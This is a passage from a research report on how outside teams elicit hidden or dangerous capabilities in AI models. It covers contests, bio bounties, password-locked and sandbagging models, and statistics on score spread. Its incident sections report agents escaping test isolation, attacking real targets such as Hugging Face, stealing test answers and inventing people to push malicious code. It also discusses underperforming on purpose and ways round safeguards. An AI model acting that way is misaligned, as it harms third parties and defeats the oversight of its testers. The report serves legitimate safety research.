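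The hourly rate was probably not the obstacle, since it was well above what CAI's developers count as the cost of human security work. But a firm needs paid work all year, and a few weeks of work that the institute may reject is a poor substitute for a contract. The bounty was better suited to individuals and small teams. Palisade tried to make its own small awards more attractive with the prospect of further work. According to *Expression of Interest, AI Misalignment Bounty*, people who sent the best submissions might be invited to work on contract.

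A licence could attract some firms, because those that already have a good harness would only have to convert it to Inspect. But £15,000 is unlikely to persuade a company such as XBOW to hand over the harness its business depends on.

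## Why open competitions cannot easily probe hazardous capabilities

Palisade could open its hacking contests to thousands of strangers because entrants attacked practice servers, and breaking into one harms nobody and yields nothing useful outside the contest. Organisers rarely have a similarly safe substitute for testing other dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Even hacking tests become hard to open to the public once agents are good enough to attack real systems.

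### Dangerous questions and answers

An open contest has to show entrants the tasks, and the organiser usually lets people discuss the solutions afterwards. A good set of tasks on biological weapons would list where an inexperienced person is likely to fail, and the marking key would explain how to get past those points, so both would be useful to someone planning an attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a question set of this kind, which OpenAI wrote with the company Gryphon Scientific. The multiple-choice questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat and focus on knowledge that people in the field seldom write down. OpenAI has not published the questions, which also keeps the answers out of training data but means that only OpenAI and its partners can check the set for faults like those in CORE-Bench.

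### Winning methods that help attackers

A contest helps other testers most when the winner explains the method, but on dangerous tasks the same explanation also helps attackers. DARPA accepted some of this risk when it required its finalists to release systems that find software flaws. Those systems also write patches, which a program's owner can install within days, but biology has no equally quick fix.

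Organisers who work with hazardous material therefore restrict publication. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The restriction is reasonable, but it prevents other teams from reproducing the result or building on it. They also couldn't check whether a secret harness that raised a score had brought out a real ability or exploited the grader, as some agents did in Palisade's Misalignment Bounty.

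### Vetting the entrants

Thousands of teams registered for Cyber Apocalypse, far more than any organiser could vet. Developers vet people who want models with fewer safeguards and admit them selectively. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three levels of access for security work. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first, which covers defence. Only organisations can apply for the second, which adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet each member of that group together. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the Rosalind Biodefense programme gives vetted developers and US government partners access to the company's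 biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

These rules tend to exclude the people open contests are good at finding. Land built his ARC-AGI-2 solver alone, and the developer whose coding agents climbed a hacking scoreboard in two hours had no security training. Vetting teams look for an institutional affiliation or a professional record in the field, but neither result required one.

Honest teams can also have material stolen, so every team that receives an unreleased model or a secret question set gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information and calls both incidents near-misses.

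### Refusals that hide the ability

A contestant who asks a public model for help with a pathogen will probably get a refusal. To protect against hacking misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers that look for abuse, and searches for abuse afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A team that spent weeks sending dangerous questions might well be flagged, and its scores would then fall for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

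Refusals can change a test's conclusion even when the developer runs it. OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-5.4 on the Gryphon questions. The model beats the experts' consensus score of 80% if refusals and evasive answers count as correct, and falls below it if they don't. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 15. It scores 70% or 85% depending on how refusals are counted, and the share it could answer correctly may be anywhere in that range. A tester with a version that doesn't refuse can find out by asking the refused questions again, but an outside contestant has to break the safeguards first, so a competition's ranking would partly reward skill at jailbreaking.

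### Biology needs a laboratory

A chatbot can answer questions about laboratory work correctly and still be little use to a beginner doing that work. To measure how much it helps, researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

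Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received no laboratory training beyond safety, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

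Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. The core tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

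On other measures, the group with AI models did somewhat better. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but there may be none.

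The trial also tested how well novices could elicit the models' capabilities. Participants had four hours of general chatbot training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. But participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so using them more in the same way would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, or as an estimate of what people could do with better tools built around the models.

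Independent elicitation teams could build those tools, but testing them would be very expensive. The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $450,000. Testing harnesses from ten teams would require ten groups of novices, plus a group without models. Those ten groups would need 770 people, even at a group size that had already proved too small. The results would also arrive late. This trial ended in August 2025 and its paper appeared in February 2026, after each of the three companies had released stronger models.

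### Agents that leave the test

To see the most a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards and give it good tools and plenty of time. In July 2026 two organisations discovered that agents tested in this way had attacked real targets.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns a comparison of two simulated networks, on which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had switched off the developers' misuse classifiers and left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as an attacker would. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 across nine of its 43 runs and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

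Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, and it can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was acting in the real world.

A faulty task description may have contributed to the rule-breaking. In some runs it led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed, although agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct. The institutes' joint exercise a year earlier also had faulty instructions, but those only lowered the agents' scores. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were no longer independent.

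OpenAI (2026) reports a larger case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an in-house hacking test. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in the one service they could use to install software, then took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident for OpenAI together with METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. In a contest, the stolen solutions would have counted as correct answers.

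Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed more cases on the same day as the UK institute.

An open contest would make such behaviour harder to stop. UK AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm because the agents were on its own machines, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Contestants usually run agents on their own computers, where the organiser might learn of an attack only from the victim. DARPA avoided this by having every system run in a set environment under fixed rules. An organiser could do the same for dangerous tests, though that would restrict what teams can build. It also might not contain the agents, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment designed to be highly isolated.

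The necessary precautions are also too demanding for most volunteer teams. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. It was ready to resume most of its testing only around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and revising how it designs tests.

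### Invitation-only biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to test their models on biological threats, but testers must apply and be accepted. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its separate bounties into a standing private programme.

| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| What earns it | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | A new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions |
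| Model | GPT-5.6 (also GPT-5.5 until 27 July) | A copy of the latest, most advanced model with its live classifiers |
| Entry | Application and non-disclosure agreement | Application, invitation and non-disclosure agreement |

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) tested for one by requiring a single prompt to get answers to all five secret questions in a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had ten questions. The top reward was $25,000 for GPT-5.5 and has since doubled, perhaps because jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because OpenAI wants more applicants.

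The bounties measure how well the safeguards hold. An unclaimed reward could mean that the safeguards worked, or that the model could not have answered the questions even without them. A successful claim gives slightly more evidence of ability, because Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy. But Anthropic can already test a version without safeguards on its own questions, so a jailbreak mainly reveals a weakness in the safeguards. The bounties also don't pay anyone to build a harness that makes the model better at biology.

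The programmes also give up much of the variety of an open contest. The programme described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) started with participants from the previous year's programme and invited experienced red teamers to apply. Anthropic said it kept the programme invitation-only so that it could answer submissions promptly.

### Expert teams under contract

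A developer can give a contractor access that it would never give everyone who enters an open competition. Irregular, for example, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.4 with up to 1,000 turns per challenge. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave Redwood Research and METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them run models at unusually high rates.

Irregular was the only outside firm whose results on hacking ability appeared in OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4, while 156 AI-assisted teams had registered for the NeuroGrid competition. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of finding a method that reveals a hidden ability, and a 1% chance per year of leaking the model or the tasks. If the teams are independent, three teams have a 27% chance of finding the method and a 3% chance of a leak within a year. With 50 teams, those chances rise to 99% and 39%. A developer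 that cares more about leaks than about missed abilities will choose three teams.

Contractors are also less varied than the entrants to an open competition, because they tend to come from the same small profession. A firm that wants another contract has some reason not to annoy the client. A developer could reduce the loss of variety by hiring firms with different backgrounds and not telling them about one another's methods.

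### Harmless proxy tasks

Testers can also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that seems to need the same skills, as Hong and colleagues did with their virus. OpenAI uses 108 questions based on ProtocolQA, a dataset from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes a common published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it and asks how to fix it. Because such a set contains nothing secret, an organiser could open a contest on it to any number of teams.

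Benchmark scores are hard to link to the danger itself. On the ProtocolQA questions, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below the experts' consensus of 54%. On a private set of virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, every model beat the median expert's 22.1%. The two results suggest opposite conclusions about whether the models outperform experts. Part of the contradiction comes from the baselines, since a consensus of experts is usually harder to beat than the median expert. The rest may reflect the different skills each set requires, and neither result shows which set is closer to what an attacker would need.

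OpenAI wrote another set, TroubleshootingBench, to test something closer to real laboratory skill. Scientists described 52 procedures that they had used themselves and wrote three questions about each. The procedures aren't available online, so a model can't have memorised them. But keeping them unavailable means withholding them from outside teams, and the main advantage of a harmless task is that those teams can work on it.

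A good proxy also makes it risky again to publish the winning harness. If success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one, the harness will probably work on both, and an attacker can download it. If the harness works only on the harmless task, the contest was safe but gives little evidence about the dangerous capability. Harnesses can be this narrow, as when one built for a single ARC-AGI-3 game failed on another.

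### Closed government tests

A government institute can test with safeguards off, on tasks it never publishes. UK AISI did so with Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to withstand attack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

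The successes were on a network that nobody was defending, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. But UK AISI considers the results a lower bound and says that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

Those possible improvements matter most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have succeeded in a different harness. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so having a second team try its own harness would add little to the cost of five months of construction. It would be harder to find a team that both the institute and the developer would trust with an unguarded model. UK AISI plans to test other companies' models on the network, which would allow comparisons between models but still leave elicitation to a single team.

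### The reply from open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it so that it stops refusing, and test it without permission. One argument against closed testing is therefore that it mostly keeps out honest researchers, because attackers already have what they need. Willison (2026) makes the related complaint that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. He was writing about the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff used open models to reconstruct what had happened.

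Open weights remove some of the obstacles. Entrants wouldn't have to jailbreak the model, every team would have the same one, and no developer would have to hand over an unreleased one. The institutes' joint exercise used open models, as did a large prize contest to find failures.

Using an open model doesn't make the tasks less dangerous. An organiser who wants to know whether the model can help someone make a pathogen still needs questions about how to make it and an answer key, and publishing those would help even people without AI. Confirming a result still requires a laboratory. Agents can still act outside the test environment, and no company monitors a downloaded model for misuse. A winning method would also be harder to contain, since a developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

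A contest on an open model also gives little idea of what the same teams could get a stronger closed model to do. An organiser can still use open models and harmless tasks to learn how much teams' methods vary, then pass the best methods to the few testers with access to the closed model and the dangerous tasks.

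## Models with a known hidden ability: can independent teams find it?

Open models also let researchers measure how well elicitation works. Nobody knows an ordinary model's full capability, so a team's score can't be checked against it. Some researchers have therefore trained models to hide a known ability, then tried to recover it or asked another team to try. In several of these experiments, a little further training recovered the ability, but prompting did not.

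### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Running such a model with its password shows what it can do. Researchers can then try to elicit the ability without the password and calculate how much of the gap they recover:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

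If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a method that raises its score to 50% has recovered 75% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and learns from whether each one was correct.

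On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less. Final scores on code and maths came close to the scores with the password, but scores on explaining faults stayed well below them. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each had its own password.

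The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the fine-tuned locked model often scored far below its score with the password, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

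Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the ability in writing code and explaining faults. It did worse in maths because the locked model so rarely gave a right answer that there was little to reward.

### The Elicitation Game

Greenblatt and colleagues hadn't tried to make their models resist clever prompts, so their results are weak evidence about how well prompting works. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with other methods, using password-locked models and a tougher variant. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally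 while processing text, failed.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach.

Le and colleagues found that a different kind of steering does work on the multiple-choice questions. The earlier kind adds a fixed amount to the activations, while theirs sets them to a chosen value along one direction:

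h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, v is a direction of length one, and t is the value along v when the model performs honestly. In one small model, this value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Adding 40 to the locked value would give only 12 and leave the model locked, but setting the value to 68 unlocks the model.

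On the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, this method recovered 99% of the gap for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 94% for the base Mistral-7B and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. On Le and colleagues' own eleven password-locked models, it recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning. It failed on their reproduction of the tougher variant.

These rates show that the ability was still there, but they probably overstate how useful the method would be in a real test. Le and colleagues found the honest value by running the locked models with the password, but a tester who had the password could just use it. They list a few honest examples as another possible source of the value. Anyone who can edit activations also has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and could usually fine-tune the model instead, as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*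 (2026) acknowledges about its own similar methods.

### The UK institute's auditing game

In those studies, the elicitors knew that the models were hiding something. UK AISI and its partners made the task more realistic by separating the people who prepared the models from those who tested them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared three normal models and two that were sandbagging, or performing below their ability. A second team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging.

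The preparing team chose five sets of tasks: common-sense and multi-step reasoning, code completion, graduate-level science questions, noughts and crosses, and 78 hacking challenges from InterCode-CTF. For the first 160 person-hours, the testers could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. For the next 80 person-hours, they could also train the models.

| Model | What it was doing | Testers' confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
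|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on InterCode-CTF only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Performing normally | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Performing normally | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Performing normally | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the testers classified one model correctly. They suspected all three normal models and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The rules may have made the testers look more confident in their wrong answers than they were, because winning required at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% for each normal model.

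Training on one correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password, and the testers changed their minds about it. They also cleared Maple, but they wrongly cleared Oak and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, which raised its InterCode-CTF score by about 35 percentage points. The password adds only 13 points, so the training must have improved Oak beyond the ability it was hiding.

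The type of training mattered too. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score, and training the two sandbaggers not to refuse harmful requests didn't recover their hidden abilities. Even a team with full access could therefore miss an ability if it trained the model on the wrong tasks.

The final score of two out of five understates how well training brought out the models' abilities. The testers had to decide why a score was low, which was hard because normal models sometimes improved with training too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science questions. An elicitation team only needs to raise the score, and one demonstration was enough for both sandbaggers.

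The game had only one testing team, so it can't show how much a second would have added. The testers also had more time in the second phase, though they had failed to expose Cedar in 160 hours without training. Two of the researchers write in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary by Taylor, Black and colleagues, that several testing teams would have been better than giving one team more access partway through. With several teams at each level of access, the institute could have compared the value of adding a team with that of allowing training.

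### More prompting teams or more access

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and training more directly. The researchers asked three forms of one open model to find security flaws in short pieces of code: unlocked, password-locked, and a tougher version built to resist elicitation. The table gives the share of difficult flaws that each form reported.

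| Elicitation method | Unlocked | Password-locked | Tougher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Prompt with one solved example | 81.0% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Ten rounds of prompting by a weaker model | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| 64 steps of training on unrelated conversations | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| 2 steps of training on a weaker model's answers to similar tasks | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

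For the password-locked model, persistent prompting closed about 55% of the gap to the unlocked model's plain-prompt score, while two steps of training on the task closed about 86%. But the same two steps cut the unlocked model's score from 71.2% to 23.5%, probably because the weaker model's answers to hard tasks were mostly wrong. A team that trains a model should therefore keep the earlier versions and report the best score.

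If ten teams had tried only these prompts on the tougher version, they would all have reported zero and wrongly agreed that the model lacked the ability. An eleventh team that trained the model on unrelated conversations would have seen it find 40% of the flaws after 512 steps, though still no more than 14% after 384. Another prompting team might have discovered a better prompt, but ten more teams using the same prompts would have added nothing. Access to training can therefore matter as much as the number of teams.

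Prompting is sometimes the stronger approach. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of worrying behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, in 56 models. The most effective tools for finding these behaviours used other models to write varied prompts. However, one revealing answer may be enough to recognise an odd behaviour, while showing an ability requires the model to do difficult work correctly.

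Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest to find the hidden triggers that made three language models behave differently. Entrants received the complete weights and could also query the models and their activations online, according to one entrant, zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Another entrant, tushard, reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that three participants fully solved one model and nobody fully solved the other two.

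The contest was harder than the auditing game because entrants didn't know what the hidden behaviour was and so had no correct examples to train on. Each model also had 671 billion parameters, too many for most people to run at home. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant's account, reports partial success from working on the weights after prompting failed.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that its most promising methods need deeper access than developers often give outside testers. A developer could keep the weights and run the training itself on examples the testers supplied. But the testers would then have to trust the developer to do this properly, which weakens the check.

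Good examples can also be hard to get. In the auditing game, the testers used demonstrations from a stronger model, but there may be no stronger model when testing the best one available. For dangerous tasks, writing a correct demonstration could itself be hazardous. A weaker model may sometimes be enough. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all of the hidden performance of password-locked models by using a weaker model to provide examples and then reward good answers.

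### Planted and natural hidden abilities

A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock may work as a simple switch, while a real model's performance could depend on its situation in more complicated ways. They had also trained the models to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues add that a model sandbagging for its own reasons might perform well whenever it detected training and underperform elsewhere.

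Planted sandbagging may also be harder to detect than real sandbagging. A model that chose to underperform would probably have to reason about when to do so and by how much, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about it because the preparing team had directly trained them to underperform. If both views are right, the auditing game made real sandbagging seem harder to detect, and easier to remove by training, than it is.

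Some evidence suggests that the results depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the planting method greatly affected how often audits succeeded, and *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, concludes the same about methods that inspect a model's internals. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* calls for more natural test models. However, Le and colleagues' steering also recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning, without a password. Such training is closer to how real sandbagging might arise, but the researchers still rewarded the sandbagging deliberately.

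Tests with planted models also leave out a common reason for low scores, which is a poor harness. GPT-4 Turbo did badly on Meta's memory tests because it had no tools and no room to reason. A password-locked model can already do the task with the right prompt, so unlocking it doesn't show what a better harness would add. A team that can train a model but gives it a poor harness may still underestimate it.

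Censored models are closer to a natural case. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied open Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. Three methods worked most reliably: adding examples of truthful answers to the prompt, fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and having the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat.

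Prompting therefore did well here, although having a model continue plain text requires control over the input that an ordinary chat service doesn't give. No method removed all the false answers. The ceiling is only an estimate, because the facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the censored models may never have known some of them.

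## What the spread between teams says about remaining headroom

Researchers who plant a hidden ability in a model can check how much of it a team recovers. With an ordinary model, testers have only the teams' scores and, sometimes, a list of the tasks each team solved. They can still estimate the headroom, much as ecologists estimate the number of species they haven't seen. Task lists give better estimates than scores, but neither can reveal an ability that no team came close to eliciting.

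### Separating skill from luck

Two runs of the same agent seldom produce the same score, so part of any spread is luck. Laboratories that measure the same sample have this problem too. They split the variance of their results (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts:

total variance = between-team variance + within-team variance

Repeated runs of the same agent measure the within-team part of the spread. Suppose there are 40 tasks and every team's agent has a 50% chance of solving each one. One run then solves 20 tasks on average, with a standard error of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2 tasks, or 7.9 percentage points. If seven teams run once each, the best score will on average be about 61% and the worst about 39%. A reader who saw that spread might credit the winner with a better harness, even though all seven agents were equally good.

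Scores vary most when every task is a coin flip. A model that always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the other 20 also averages 50%, but its score never changes. Real tasks fall somewhere in between. When Seah and colleagues tested two models on Cybench, which also has 40 tasks, scores varied between attempts by a standard deviation of only 2 to 3 points, because the models nearly always failed most of the tasks. On InterCode-CTF, where the outcomes of about half the tasks could vary between attempts, the standard deviation reached 5.5 points for one model with one of the prompts.

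With repeated runs, an organiser can estimate how much the teams really differ. Suppose the seven teams each run their agents five times on the coin-flip tasks. Luck alone would give their average scores a variance of 7.9² / 5, or about 12.5. If the observed variance is 30, the remaining 17.5 reflects real differences, so the teams' true levels have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

When laboratories measure the same sample, their errors fall on both sides of the true value, so the average of their results is a good estimate of it. But in elicitation, poor work nearly always lowers the score, so the average mainly reflects the skill of a typical team. Headroom depends on the best attainable score, and the obvious starting point for estimating that is the best observed score. That score is also the one most likely to have benefited from luck. An organiser can correct for this by running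 the winning agent several more times and counting only the new runs.

Luck can inflate a score, but it can't invent a solved task unless the agent guessed or cheated.

### Estimating the ceiling from scores

One team's score does not show how much better AI could do on the same tasks. Petrov and Volkov chose the challenges for AI vs. Humans so that AI would solve about half of them, judging by how one of Palisade's own agents had done on similar older tasks. That agent solved 14 of the 20 challenges in the competition, and four other agents solved 19 each.

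Several scores allow a rough estimate. Suppose each team's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between some low value and the ceiling. The scores of n teams then divide that interval into n + 1 gaps with the same average size. The distance from the worst score to the best covers n − 1 of these gaps, and one more lies between the best score and the ceiling. Therefore

expected headroom = (best − worst) / (n − 1)

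If five teams score 30, 34, 41, 45 and 50, the estimate is 20 / 4 = 5 points, which puts the ceiling at 55.

Another estimator uses only the top two scores:

headroom = best − second best

Robson and Whitlock published a method for estimating the end point of a distribution in 1964. Clements's *Robson1964* documents software that uses their method to judge from sightings whether a species has died out. *Estimating Times Of Extinction In The Fossil Record* (2016) explains that the last known fossil of a group is a biased estimate of when the group died out, because the fossil record is incomplete. The best score among teams similarly tends to fall short of the ceiling, although luck can push it up.

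The March 2025 contests show how much the two estimators can disagree.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved, by agent | 19, 19, 19, 19, 18, 14, 14 | 20, 5, 3, 2 |
| Headroom from the range | 5 / 6 = 0.8 | 18 / 3 = 6 |
| Headroom from the top two | 0 | 15 |
| Estimated ceiling | 19 to 19.8 of 20 | 26 to 35 of 62 |

In Cyber Apocalypse, one agent scored far ahead of three weak ones. The top-two estimator uses the gap of 15 between first and second place as the normal spacing near the ceiling, while the range estimator averages it with the small gaps below. Neither estimate is convincing, because the three low scores largely reflect unsuitable harnesses and the leading agent stopped after three hours.

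The estimates for AI vs. Humans nearly agree, but mainly because the contest had only 20 challenges. With 19 solved, the headroom could be at most one challenge, however well the models might have done on harder problems. The range estimator can exceed that limit. If an eighth team had entered and solved nothing, the estimate would have risen to 19 / 7 = 2.7 challenges, although a failed entry is no evidence that the model can do more.

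With so few teams, any such estimate is also very uncertain. *Recent progress in paleontological methods for dating the Tree of Life* gives the equivalent figures for fossils, assuming that finds occur at random. With two finds, the 95% confidence interval is nearly 29 times the observed range, while with finds in 300 rock layers it extends the range by only 1%. Under the same assumption, the four agents' results in Cyber Apocalypse are compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 20 to about 51 of the 62 challenges.

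More fundamentally, the estimates only illustrate the arithmetic, because the agents used different models and so had no common ceiling, and because several of the agents came from Palisade.

### The union of solved tasks

Two teams can get the same score by solving different tasks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports how GPT-5 Pro did on 48 of the hardest problems, once in OpenAI's web app and once in Epoch AI's own harness. The model solved six each time, so both estimators would put the headroom at zero. But together the two runs solved eight different problems, only four of which were solved both times. The difference may be due to luck rather than the harnesses, but either way the model could solve at least two more problems than its score showed.

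When many teams compete, their entries together can solve far more tasks than the best entry alone. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 913 teams entered the first contest on the ARC puzzles, in 2020, and that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the entries combined would have solved 49%. No single entry did that well until 2024, when the best scored 55.5% using newer methods. The techniques of 2020 could therefore solve more than twice as many puzzles as the winner did, but nobody put them together in one program.

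The combined score of several teams reflects more attempts at each problem than any one team's score. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams solved between 13% and 26% each, averaging 19%, and together they solved about 35%. Epoch AI considers 35% too high as a measure of human ability, because people got several attempts at each problem and the AI model got one. It also thinks 19% is too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects.

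The spread in that competition is no wider than luck would produce. If the eight problems that somebody solved were the only feasible ones, and every team had a 55% chance of solving each one, the best and worst of eight teams would differ by about 17 points on average. The observed difference was 13 points. The teams may still have had different strengths, but the scores don't show that one was better than another.

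Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among those the teams propose. In a hacking contest, finding the flag confirms that an attempt worked, so an attacker could get most of the benefit of the union by running every harness in turn. Eight answers to a maths problem are much less useful when only one is right and there is no answer key.

### Estimating the tasks that nobody solved

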